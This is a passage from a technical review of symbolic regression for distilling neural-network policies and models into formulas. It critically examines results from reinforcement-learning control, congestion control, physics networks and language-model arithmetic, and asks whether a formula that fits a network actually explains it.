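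A genetic search could perform PROPEL's second step, although PROPEL itself doesn't use one. On three control problems, including a racing game, PROPEL significantly outperformed earlier ways of learning programs. One of its programs for the car's accelerator chooses between two standard controllers based on whether the car is near the middle of the track. The controllers differ in one number, which is 0.45 in one and 0.39 in the other.

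### Searching for reward directly

In DSP, a 2021 method by Landajuela and colleagues, a recurrent network generates formulas and learns from the reward they obtain. This removes the need for imitation in tasks with a single action, but tasks with several actions still require a trained policy network as an anchor.

Guo, Zhang and colleagues, in *Efficient Symbolic Policy Learning with Differentiable Symbolic Expression* (2023), use gradient descent instead. To make this possible, their method, ESPL, starts with a network that contains all the operators at once. Its units compute sines, exponentials, products and quotients, and its weights serve as the constants. A random switch multiplies each weight by 1 with probability $p_i$ and by 0 otherwise. Training adjusts the weights and the probabilities together to increase the reward, while adding the penalty

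$$\max\Big(\sum_i p_i-l_{\min},\,0\Big)$$

The sum is the expected number of open connections. The target $l_{\min}$ starts at the total number of connections and falls during training, so fewer stay open, and the ones that remain form a short formula. When Guo and colleagues replaced the switches with a penalty on the size of the weights, the reward of a simulated two-legged walker fell from 309 to 7.

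They compared ESPL with DSP, with seven methods for training networks, and with formulas that imitate the best available network. Higher is better throughout:

| Task | Imitation | DSP | ESPL | Best network method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 212 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Mountain car | 95.2 | 99.1 | 94.0 | 95.4 |
| Pendulum | −1,207 | −155 | −152 | −145 |
| Double pendulum | 637 | 9,150 | 9,360 | 9,360 |
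| Pendulum swing-up on a cart | −19 | 892 | 890 | 893 |
| Lunar lander | 56 | 261 | 284 | 277 |
| One-legged hopper | 47 | 2,122 | 2,442 | 2,744 |
| Two-legged walker | −111 | 312 | 309 | 314 |

Imitation came last of the ten methods on every task except the mountain car, the problem on which it had worked for Hein and colleagues. On cart-pole, ESPL found a short formula that always earns the full reward, $17.17\,\theta+1.2\,\omega$, where $\theta$ is the pole's angle and $\omega$ its angular velocity. A lack of good short formulas therefore can't explain imitation's failure on that task.

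The imitation results in the paper by Landajuela and colleagues are weaker evidence against genetic programming than they appear. They come from deep symbolic regression, in which a recurrent network generates the expressions, applied to data from the teacher's own trajectories. For each action, the procedure kept the expression with the lowest error, whereas DSP kept the policy with the best reward from at least three training runs. Testing several low-error formulas in the environment and keeping the one with the highest reward would have taken little extra work.

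The methods also differ in how many episodes they need. Imitation used 1,000 recorded episodes per task, not counting the teacher's training. DSP used 2 million episodes on the first five tasks and 400,000 on the last three, while ESPL used between 500 and 3,000 and needed no teacher. Guo and colleagues say that ESPL needs thousands of times fewer episodes than DSP. That is true of the first five tasks, where the ratio is 4,000, but on the last three it is between 133 and 400.

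### A short formula for a pendulum

Imitation can work on a task of this kind. The local search in *Programmatic Policy Extraction by Iterative Local Search* imitated a trained network with the help of DAgger, and the short formula it found after four iterations swings a pendulum up and balances it:

$$a=\sin\theta\times\cos\Big(\exp\big(\operatorname{sign}(\dot\theta-1+e^{2\cos\theta})\big)\Big)$$

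Here $\theta$ is the angle from upright, $\dot\theta$ is the angular velocity and $a$ is the torque. The formula is simpler than it looks. The sign is practically always 1 or −1, so the outer cosine takes only two values, $\cos(e)\approx-0.91$ and $\cos(1/e)\approx0.93$. The policy is therefore

$$a\approx\begin{cases}-0.91\sin\theta & \text{if }\dot\theta+e^{2\cos\theta}>1\\[2pt] \phantom{-}0.93\sin\theta & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

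If positive torque increases $\theta$, the first case pushes the pendulum towards upright by the shorter route and the second pushes it away. Near the top, $e^{2\cos\theta}$ is about 7, so the first case applies unless the pendulum is moving fast in the negative direction.

The short formula has 12 tokens. The program from iteration 56 has 121 but earned only slightly more reward, so most of its extra length therefore reproduces details of the network's behaviour that hardly affect the task. An imitation score alone doesn't separate these details from the ones that matter, so it is worth testing the shorter formulas from a Pareto front on the task before choosing the most accurate one.

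### Congestion control

SymbolicPCC has the strongest published results for a distilled policy among the experiments described here. Sharan and colleagues compared their formulas with Aurora, the network design they distilled, on an emulated link. One test used a link of 30 megabits per second that drops some packets at random. In the other, the capacity switched between 20 and 40 megabits every five seconds. The deviation is the mean squared difference between the data rate achieved and the capacity:

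| Controller | Arithmetic operations per decision | Time per decision (microseconds) | Deviation, lossy link | Deviation, oscillating link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | 1,488 | 864 | 26.29 | 53.22 |
| Aurora with 95% of its weights removed | 74 | 703 | 83.66 | 103.53 |
| Formula, unbranched | 48 | 23 | 7.29 | 85.03 |
| Formula, branched | 63 | 37 | 4.14 | 43.83 |
| BBR, a hand-written algorithm | – | under 10 | 92.96 | 123.82 |

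The formulas are 23 to 38 times as fast as the network, but little of this speedup comes from doing less arithmetic. The heavily pruned network needs almost as few operations as the branched formula but still takes 19 times as long. Most of the network's 864 microseconds must therefore be overhead from the software that runs it, and a more efficient implementation might close much of the gap.

On the lossy link, both formulas stayed closer to capacity than the network did. The size of this advantage is uncertain because each figure seems to come from a single trace. Dividing the total throughput by the mean gives 26 readings for a run of 25 seconds. A single reading of 8 megabits per second adds 18.6 to the deviation, nearly the entire difference between 26.29 and 7.29. One slow second at the start could account for the result, and Sharan and colleagues report no repeated runs or error bars.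 (They also give the loss rate as 1% in one place and 2% in another.)

On the oscillating link, the unbranched formula did clearly worse than the Aurora network. If that trace also has 26 readings, each second a controller takes to notice a 20-megabit jump adds about 15 to its error. By that estimate, the unbranched formula reacted a total of about two seconds later than Aurora over the whole run, and the branched formula less than a second earlier.

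These links lie outside the training conditions. With standard packets of 1,500 bytes, 30 megabits per second is 2,500 packets per second, five times the fastest training link, and the 30-millisecond delay is shorter than any in training. Sharan and colleagues chose this mismatch to test robustness. The results therefore reflect how the controllers extrapolate, not how closely the formulas copy the network under familiar conditions.

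### Branching by network condition

The branched version consists of four formulas and a selector. To define the branches, Sharan and colleagues ran a general network on a grid of bandwidths, delays, queue sizes and loss rates, and grouped the runs by the reward earned. They obtained four clusters and read off the range of conditions in each:

| Branch | Average reward | Bandwidth (packets per second) | Delay (milliseconds) | Packet loss |
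|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96 | 100–200 | 350–500 | 4–5% |
| 2 | 577 | 200–250 | 250–350 | 2–3% |
| 3 | 1,046 | 250–350 | 150–250 | 2–3% |
| 4 | 1,517 | 350–500 | 50–150 | 0–2% |

Queue size made no clear difference, so all branches share the same range. Sharan and colleagues then trained a separate network for each branch and distilled each network into a formula.

A controller can't directly observe its link's bandwidth or loss rate, so the selector compares the current statistics with those recorded during clustering and picks the branch of the nearest examples. It also keeps a history of its choices to prevent erratic jumps between distant branches.

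Taken literally, the four ranges cover only about 7% of the combinations of bandwidth, delay and loss in the original training range. For example, a fast link with a long delay falls outside all four, but the selector still assigns it to one. The branches are better understood as specialized for four levels of link quality, from bad to good.

The branched formulas imitate four specialised networks, but the published comparison includes only Aurora. The comparison therefore can't show whether the lower deviation on the oscillating link comes from using formulas or from using specialists. Running the four networks with the same selector would show which.

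### Can a student beat its teacher?

The unbranched formula's result on the lossy link raises the question of how an imitation can outperform the original. Sharan and colleagues suggest that congestion control is largely a matter of rules, which suit a symbolic form, and that their pruning removes noise from the teacher's behaviour. To separate the effect of formulas from that of distillation in general, they first trained a network half the size of Aurora to imitate it, and then distilled the smaller network into a formula. The average rewards were:

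| Policy | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Aurora | 832 |
| Half-size network imitating Aurora | 641 |
| Formula imitating the half-size network | 687 |

The formula scored 7% higher than its immediate teacher, the smaller network, so a student can apparently beat the policy it imitates. Distilling Aurora into the smaller network lost 191 points, and the formula regained 46 of them, which left it 17% below Aurora. The experiment was meant to explain the case of a formula distilled directly from Aurora, but it doesn't include one. Without repeated runs, it is also unclear whether the 46-point gain is more than chance.

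The formula also carries a flag from one decision to the next, which Aurora does not. Any advantage from the flag would come from memory rather than from the symbolic form. Testing the formula without the flag, or giving Aurora one, would separate the effects of memory and symbolic form.

Students that are not formulas can also beat their teachers. In Acero and Li's experiments with a four-legged robot, models made of many small decision trees earned more reward than the neural teachers on all four gaits, by 2% for pacing, 3% for trotting, nearly 7% for bounding and over 10% for walking. The formulas fitted the teachers much less well and failed when they acted alone. But when formula and teacher alternated step by step, the pair beat the teacher by 12% at pacing and 10% at bounding. The teachers were not optimal, so small departures from their actions can evidently help, as long as something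 corrects the harmful ones.

Some independent evidence suggests that the symbolic form helps on unfamiliar tasks. Guo and colleagues extended ESPL to produce formulas for new variants of a task from a few trial runs. In one experiment, a simulated runner had to reach target speeds outside the training range. The rewards of two network-based methods fell as training went on, which they attribute to overfitting, while the formulas were less affected. The formulas were learned from reward, not by imitating a teacher network, so the result supports the claim about generalisation but not the claim that imitation improves a policy.

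### Genetic search against a trained transformer

In 2026, Wang and colleagues compared genetic programming with a transformer on their artificial grazing agents. The transformer takes a table of observations and actions and outputs a formula token by token. They trained it without using any agents, by generating 450,100 random formulas, computing each one's actions on random observations, and having the transformer learn to recover the formula from the resulting table.

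They then distilled 243 agents with both methods. The transformer took an average of 0.63 seconds per agent when it followed only the most promising continuation of a formula, and 4.08 seconds when it kept five. In both settings, it had higher mean accuracy on held-out observations than every genetic search, including 45-minute runs. The transformer used 64 rows per agent, while the genetic search scored its candidates on all 512.

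These times leave out the training, which took 14.5 hours for a large initial transformer and 13.5 hours for the smaller one they used. The combined 28 hours comes to about seven minutes for each of the 243 agents. Genetic runs of 45 minutes for all 243 agents would take 182 hours, so the transformer saves time from the 38th agent onwards. Against three-minute runs, it would save time only with more than 560 agents. Comparing clock time also favours the transformer, because its training used an H100, a costly data-centre processor. Changing the inputs, actions or operators means training the transformer again, whereas a genetic search can start immediately.

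The test observations were random numbers between 0 and 1, like the inputs the transformer was trained on. Many of them would rarely occur on the grid. A genetic search can fit real roll-outs as easily as random rows, but the transformer might do worse on tables unlike those in its training data. Wang and colleagues didn't test this, nor did they let the formulas control the agents in place of their networks, so their comparison covers only imitation.

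The choice of agents probably made all the formulas look better. The simulations produced 5.6 million agents, and one condition for including an agent was that at least 75% of its actions gained as much energy as possible. Agents gain energy by eating grass, so this condition favours agents that head for the most grass, a policy that a single argmax expresses well.

The same bias works against the decision trees in the comparison, which had at most 5, 10 or 20 splits. Each split compares one input with a constant, so a tree can't directly test which of two inputs is larger. It has to approximate the diagonal boundary between them with a staircase. For two inputs drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, evenly spaced steps with $n$ splits leave an error of

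$$\frac{1}{2(n+1)}$$

Trees with 5, 10 and 20 splits reach accuracies of about 92%, 95% and 98%, and comparing four inputs takes many more splits. The formula $\operatorname{argmax}(x,y)$ is exact with three nodes. Wang and colleagues also consider even the smallest trees harder to read, because a reader has to trace them path by path.

Decision trees have the advantage over formulas when a policy is made of thresholds. In the square of corridors, a tree with three splits reproduces the cart's teacher exactly. Two splits cover being too far to either side, and the third covers reaching the bend. A formula without an "if" operator must express the same conditions through arithmetic, which makes it much longer.

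## Whether the formula explains the network

An imitation search compares outputs with outputs. A close match shows that the formula and the network behave alike on the recorded inputs, which is less than showing that the formula explains the network. Two tiny networks illustrate the difference. Write $\mathrm{relu}(u)$ for a curve that many networks apply to their sums, which returns $u$ if $u$ is positive and 0 otherwise:

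$$A(x,y)=y+\mathrm{relu}(x-y)\qquad\qquad B(x,y)=x+\mathrm{relu}(y-x)$$

Suppose network $A$ computes $y + \mathrm{relu}(x-y)$ and network $B$ computes $x + \mathrm{relu}(y-x)$. Both return the larger of the two numbers for every input, so $\max(x,y)$ imitates either one with zero loss. At $x=5$ and $y=2$, however, the relu unit outputs 3 in $A$ and 0 in $B$. Switching the unit off makes $A$ return $y$ and $B$ return $x$. A reader can't predict either result from the formula $\max(x,y)$, because no part of it corresponds to the unit.

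A formula can therefore fail as an explanation even if it never gives a wrong output. It can also fail by giving different outputs from the network on inputs that the search didn't use. Running the network on new inputs exposes this second kind of failure. Detecting the first kind requires examining the parts of the network, or changing them and observing the effect, because $A$ and $B$ agree on every input.

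Whether the formula explains the network matters if the network stays in use and people rely on the formula to predict what it will do, but not if the formula replaces the network, as Verma and colleagues' racing program did.

### Outside the recorded inputs

Cybiński, van Zwol and colleagues (2026), in *TetrisCNN for interpretable detection of phases of matter*, measured how much the outputs of formulas differ from a network's on unfamiliar inputs. Their data are snapshots of a quantum simulator, an eight-by-eight array of atoms whose spins are recorded as +1 or −1. The laser settings change over a few microseconds, and the pattern of spins changes with them. One network classifies snapshots as coming from before or after a marked change early in this sweep. Another estimates the strength of the laser drive.

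Both networks use a design called TetrisCNN, which reduces each snapshot to a few averages over the array and passes these to a small ordinary network that computes the output. Cybiński and colleagues used PySR to fit formulas to the small network. They then ran the network and the formulas on three families of made-up arrays: paramagnetic (without regular order), ferromagnetic (all spins alike) and antiferromagnetic (alternating like a chessboard). They made each array by flipping four randomly chosen spins in a fixed pattern.

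The first table gives the $R^2$ of each formula against the network, where $z$ is the single average that the classifier uses:

| Formula | Ordinary snapshots | Paramagnetic | Ferromagnetic | Antiferromagnetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier: $8.60z$ | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Classifier: $-z^2+6.35z-1.22$ | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| Classifier: $-1.55z^2+5.69z-1.19$ | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.56 | 0.97 |
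| Classifier: a cubic | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 1.00 |
| Laser drive: shortest | 0.82 | −5.9 | −4.8 | −0.62 |
| Laser drive: middle | 0.91 | −7.1 | −0.04 | −0.26 |
| Laser drive: longest | 0.92 | −6.3 | 0.38 | 0.12 |

The second gives the Spearman rank correlation, which is 1 if the formula ranks the arrays of a family in the same order as the network and −1 if it reverses the order:

| Formula | Paramagnetic | Ferromagnetic | Antiferromagnetic |
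|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier: each of the four | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| Laser drive: shortest | −0.31 | −0.90 | 0.72 |
| Laser drive: middle | −0.31 | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| Laser drive: longest | −0.25 | 0.87 | 0.76 |

A formula's fit on ordinary snapshots poorly predicts its fit on the made-up arrays. Among the classifier formulas, the one with an $R^2$ of 0.99 does worst on ferromagnetic arrays, worse even than the crude straight line. The formulas for the laser drive fail badly on paramagnetic arrays. An $R^2$ of −5.9 means that the squared error is 6.9 times that of always guessing the family's average.

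That figure is less bad than it looks, because the arrays within a family differ in only a few spins. The network's output may therefore vary little among them, and $R^2$ divides the error by this variation. Cybiński and colleagues also report that the formulas' predictions stayed grouped by family and mostly within the usual range. The rank correlations are a more serious problem. On ferromagnetic arrays, the shortest formula for the laser drive nearly reverses the network's order (−0.90), while the next one largely preserves it (0.90), although both had fitted the ordinary snapshots quite well. Adding division or exponentials to the operators didn't change the overall results.

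The proposed remedy is to find a formula for only the boundary between the classes, since a snapshot's class depends only on which side it falls. For this network, the boundary is a single threshold, an average spin of 0.387. A formula for the boundary gave the same class as the network for every made-up array. This test was rather easy, though, because the arrays' average spins were not close to the threshold. With four flips in an array of 64 atoms, an antiferromagnetic pattern has an average between −0.125 and 0.125, and a ferromagnetic one has an average of 0.875 or −0.875.

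A less demanding approach is to fit a formula only near one chosen input. Tan and colleagues compared one such method, SLIME, with LIME, a widely used method that fits a weighted sum of the inputs. They used five points in each of eight datasets. At all ten points from the two datasets with numerical targets, SLIME matched the network better than LIME did, but its $R^2$ was negative at four of them, so even a local formula can fit the network worse than a constant does.

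### Two restarts, two stories

Suppose a network controls the heating of a building from two readings, the outdoor temperature $T$ and the temperature $W$ of a wall. In all the recordings, the wall is exactly 10 degrees warmer than the air outside. The network computes

$$23-0.7\,T-0.3\,W$$

One run of the search returns $20-T$, and a restart returns $30-W$. Both match the network perfectly on the recordings. A reader would conclude from the first formula that the heating responds to the weather, and from the second that it responds to the building. Suppose the owner then insulates the wall, so that it stays 15 degrees warmer than outdoors instead of 10. The first formula predicts no change in the heating and the second predicts a drop of 5 units, but the network's output drops by 1.5.

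Cox and colleagues got a similar result when they tried to use two outputs of their nuclear-collision simulator to predict how readily particles scatter. For one set of collisions, the formula they selected doesn't contain the second output. They point out that the two outputs are strongly anticorrelated, so once a formula contains one, adding the other improves the fit too little to justify the extra nodes. The second output's absence from the formula is therefore not evidence that it has no effect.

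They ran PySR 25 times and got different expressions of similar accuracy. When several were equally accurate, simple and well behaved, they preferred those that turned up more consistently. This is a sensible way to avoid choosing a formula that one random population produced by chance, but it doesn't show that the preferred formula is the right one. In the heating example, suppose the gap between wall and air varies slightly around 10 degrees. A deviation of $\delta$ gives $20-T$ an error of $0.3\delta$ and $30-W$ an error of $0.7\delta$, so $20-T$ fits better. It also has only three nodes, while the network's own rule has nine. With a modest complexity penalty, every successful run returns $20-T$, so even twenty restarts would all leave out the wall temperature, which the network uses.

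All twenty runs share the same recordings, operators and penalty, so they also share whatever bias these introduce. Changing the recordings is more informative than repeating the search. At $T=5$ and $W=20$, the two formulas give 15 and 10, and the network gives 13.5, so this single query rules out both. The best inputs to try next are those on which rival formulas disagree. However, the network's training may not have included such inputs, in which case its outputs on them may have little to do with its normal behavior.

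A formula can also match a network closely and omit what an expert would consider the main point. Cybiński and colleagues trained a TetrisCNN classifier on a second experiment, in which physicists already knew which quantity marks the transition: the square of the average spin along one axis. A linear formula without this quantity, containing only two averages over pairs of nearby spins, reproduced 96.5% of the network's decisions. Including the square raised this to 98.3%. The gain is small overall, but near the transition it removed a disagreement of about 3% entirely. (They obtained these formulas by logistic regression, not by a genetic search.)

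Cybiński and colleagues checked this result by retraining the network rather than restarting the search. Ten new networks, trained on differently paired measurements, kept the same three internal averages, and the fitted boundaries had the same form, with coefficients that varied by up to about a fifth. This suggests that the form isn't the product of one lucky training run, though it does depend on a penalty built into the training to suppress unnecessary parts. With a weak penalty, equally accurate networks had many different internal representations.

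### Fitting a part instead of the whole

If training can shape what happens inside a network, one can design a part that has only one thing to learn and fit a formula to that part. Cranmer and colleagues did this with graph networks. One part of the network computes a message for each pair of bodies, and a second part takes a single body and the sum of the messages sent to it and outputs the body's acceleration. The second part has no other information about the other bodies, so the messages must carry everything about how one body affects another.

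There is an argument that these messages must be forces. Leave out mass, and let $\phi$ be the second part of the network for a given body. Suppose the network is exactly right for one neighbour, so that $\phi(e_1)=f_1$, where $e_1$ is the message and $f_1$ the force. If it is also right for two neighbours, then

$$\phi(e_1+e_2)=f_1+f_2=\phi(e_1)+\phi(e_2)$$

A continuous function with this property is linear. If the messages also have as many components as the force, $\phi$ can be inverted, and each message is the force after a linear transformation such as a rotation or a stretch.

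Tan and colleagues, who repeated the experiment, simulated four bodies at a time, so every body had three neighbours and never just one. The argument then allows a constant in each message as well, because three equal constants always add up to the same total, which $\phi$ can subtract. One of their formulas for bodies joined by springs was

$$\Big(\frac1r-0.9995\Big)\big(1.856\,\Delta x+0.886\,\Delta y\big)+0.032$$

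where $r$ is the distance between the bodies and $\Delta x$ and $\Delta y$ are its components. For springs with a resting length of 1, the true force is proportional to $(1/r-1)$ times $\Delta x$ in one direction and times $\Delta y$ in the other. The formula is a mixture of these two components plus a small constant, as the argument predicts.

Cranmer and colleagues checked how well a linear combination of the true force components could reproduce the largest message components, and found that the result depended heavily on the size of the message. In all eight simulations, the $R^2$ was at most 0.036 with 100 unrestricted components and at least 0.947 with only as many components as the space has dimensions. Yet the two kinds of network predict about equally well, so one could hardly tell from their outputs alone which contains a recognisable force. For a force that falls off as $1/r$,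 Tan and colleagues report mean errors of 0.26 for the unrestricted network and 0.25 for the restricted one. For electric charges, the unrestricted network was slightly better.

Tan and colleagues tried to recover formulas for two message components under each of four force laws. With restricted messages, they found the correct form in all eight cases, although some formulas contained only one of the two directions. With unrestricted messages, they found it in four of the eight.

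Fitting a formula to one part of a network can show where the network performs a step. The gravitational force on a body is proportional to that body's mass, but its acceleration isn't. The formulas recovered for the $1/r$ and $1/r^2$ laws omit the receiving body's mass. Tan and colleagues explain that sending accelerations as messages is mathematically equivalent to sending forces and dividing by mass afterwards. A formula for the final output would be the same in both cases.

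It also makes the search much smaller, the saving from $10^{18}$ candidates to two billion described at the start. Cranmer and colleagues illustrate this with a number $z$ that depends on 100 time steps, each with five measurements:

$$z=\Big(\sum_{j=1}^{100}\big[\exp(x_{j,3})+\cos(2x_{j,1})\big]\Big)^2$$

A search on the raw data has 500 input variables. A network of the form $f\big(\sum_j g(x_j)\big)$ splits the problem into $g$, which has five inputs, and $f$, which has one. With $N$ candidates for each function, separate searches test $2N$ candidates, whereas a joint search tests $N^2$ pairs.

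Another test is to put the formula back into the network and see whether the remaining parts work with it. Tan and colleagues did this with the Lorenz system, three short equations that produce chaotic motion. They mixed its three variables into ten and trained a network to compress the ten back to three and predict how these change. On new data from the trajectory used in training, replacing the prediction part with formulas raised the mean squared error from 8.2 to 15.7, which is still tiny compared with a variance of 8,631. On 200 other trajectories, the version with formulas had a much lower average error than the original network.

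A formula that predicts better than the network it imitates is useful to anyone who wants a law of motion. But it fails as an explanation of the network, because it can only be more accurate on inputs where the two differ. This also applies to the formulas of Cranmer and colleagues that generalised better than the graph network they came from.

The three formulas don't look like Lorenz's equations, partly because the network learned its own coordinates. But the coordinates can't explain why two of the formulas contain products of three variables, because Lorenz's equations multiply at most two together and a linear change of coordinates can't raise that number. These products must come from errors in the network or the search. Arbitrary coordinates are a common difficulty. Makinen and colleagues found that their networks' coordinates were fixed only up to a shift and a rotation, so they had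 to align the networks in an ensemble before averaging them.

### Good orbits without a law of gravity

A transformer has no part reserved for the effect of one body on another. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained one on the positions of planets in simulated solar systems. It predicted orbits accurately, even in systems outside its training data. They then trained it further on a small dataset to predict the force on a planet. The predicted forces were poor, and symbolic regression on them gave formulas that did not resemble Newton's law and that changed with the slice of data used.

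Predicting orbits well doesn't require a law of force. Kepler described the planets' paths as ellipses decades before Newton explained them, and a network could likewise predict an orbit by continuing a familiar shape. Vafa and colleagues conclude that their network had learned piecemeal rules of thumb.

Different runs of a search can return different formulas for the same data, so the search itself could cause some of the change in the laws. Running it on the true forces for the same slices shows how much. Vafa and colleagues also tested the transformer without using formulas. They trained it on many small invented datasets whose outputs depended only on the planets' true state, meaning their relative positions, velocities and masses. A model that works with this state should extrapolate from such data much like a reference model given the state directly, but the transformer did not.

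In similar tests with the board game Othello, models grouped positions by which moves were legal next, not by the arrangement of the board.

Both tests describe the transformer after further training on a new task, so they don't show which calculation it performs when it predicts an orbit. Vafa and colleagues chose to test behaviour because they distrust the usual method of studying a network's internal values, which is to train a simple model to predict something from them. Predicting the Othello board this way doesn't prove that the network uses the board. The result can also depend on whether the researcher labels the squares by colour or by whether they belong to the player whose turn it is.

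### Formulas for a language model

Tan and colleagues used formulas to study how Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a language model with about a billion parameters, does arithmetic. They asked it to add and multiply three-digit numbers, convert Celsius to Fahrenheit, and count the ones in strings of six binary digits. The search used only the numbers in the question and the number in the answer. The correct formula was on the Pareto front for every task except counting, but PySR's selection score ranked another formula higher each time, as described earlier for multiplication.

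A correct formula on the front shows that the model usually gets the answer roughly right, but not how it does so. The search would find $x_0x_1$ whether the answers came from long multiplication on paper or from an electronic calculator. The model could also write up to 250 tokens before the program extracted its answer, and some replies included step-by-step working, so the formula summarises a whole written procedure.

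The formula selected for counting probably describes the model badly. As printed, it gives about −4.8 for a string of six zeros, and the model is unlikely to have output anything close to that. The formula leaves out the last two digits of the string, but this may not mean that the model doesn't use them. There are only 64 six-digit binary strings, so a list of the model's outputs for all of them would be more reliable than any formula.

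The experiment on replacing layers does fit formulas to parts inside a model. Each of the 28 feed-forward blocks in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct takes in 1,536 numbers and returns 1,536. Tan and colleagues reduced these to 32 inputs and 8 outputs by principal component analysis, which keeps the combinations of numbers that vary most, and then fitted one formula to each output. To find out whether the formulas or the reduction made the model worse, they also ran the original blocks with only the reduction. The table gives the increase in perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, over the unmodified model's 10.8.

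| Blocks changed | Reduction and formulas | Reduction only | Blocks skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.57 |
| 3 | 1.65 | 1.65 | 2.25 |
| 4 | 2.55 | 2.96 | 3.82 |
| 7 | 6.38 | 10.06 | 9.26 |
| 10 | 19.72 | 58.73 | 40.82 |

Tan and colleagues conclude both that the formulas harm performance about as much as the reduction alone, so the reduction is to blame, and that the formulas clearly beat the reduction alone. These conclusions are in tension, since the first holds for up to three blocks and the second from four onwards. If the formulas imitated the reduced blocks perfectly, the two columns would be identical in every row. Where the formulas do less harm, they must therefore differ from the reduced blocks in a way that happens to help. With seven blocks, running the original blocks on reduced inputs is even worse than skipping them, so this comparison seems to introduce a separate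 problem.

Their appendix gives results for each block separately. For 24 of the 28 blocks, the degradation with formulas differs from the degradation without them by less than 0.07. The second block is an exception. The reduction alone causes a degradation of 4.8, and adding formulas raises this to 1,981.7, so the formulas are clearly responsible for most of it. This block doesn't affect the table above because Tan and colleagues started with the blocks whose replacement caused the least degradation.

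The column for skipped blocks shows that the formulas capture little of what a block does. Leaving out one block worsens the result by 0.565, and replacing it with formulas worsens it by 0.444, so the formulas recover about a fifth of the block's contribution. For up to seven blocks, they recover between a fifth and a third. The formulas therefore leave most of what these blocks do unexplained, though that may be acceptable if the goal is a faster model.

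### Reading the formula

A faithful formula explains something only to a person who can follow it. The searches measure how easy a formula is to follow by counting its nodes. Cox and colleagues note that $2x+3$ and $x^2/y$ have about the same complexity by this count. Most people could sketch the first from memory, but not the second. The count also doesn't depend on what the variables mean. A formula in a few of 32 principal components may be short, but a reader doesn't know what the components stand for.

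Tan and colleagues take physics as their model of a readable explanation: short equations whose variables and operators people already understand. Their own local formulas often fall short of it. For one person in a census dataset, SLIME estimated the probability of one of two classes as

$$\frac{1}{1.06+x_{24}+(x_{25}+x_{33})(x_{38}+32.9\,u)}\qquad\text{with}\qquad u=x_{47}+x_{48}-1.03\,(x_{11}+x_{61})(x_{24}+x_{49})$$

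Written as a single expression, this formula has 26 nodes, which is within the limits of many searches. To work out the effect of a change in $x_{11}$, a reader needs the values of all eight other variables. LIME's weighted sum gives the effect of $x_{11}$ as a single number, but it matched the network less well at this point.

A short formula in familiar quantities can show what a classifier has detected. All five methods that Cybiński and colleagues used to locate a transition in the first experiment pointed to about 1.1 microseconds. The classifier's threshold on the average spin showed that it had detected the atoms leaving their initial, nearly uniform state. Someone might otherwise have taken this for the start of antiferromagnetic order, which earlier calculations place at around 3 microseconds.

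Here the readers were the physicists who had built the network. Neither they nor Tan and colleagues report testing how well other people understood the formulas, so these studies provide no evidence that having fewer nodes makes a formula easier to understand. A direct test would be to show people a formula and ask them to predict the network's output on new inputs, or to find a fault planted in the network. Comparing their results with those of people given a decision tree or a table of examples instead would show whether the formula had helped.
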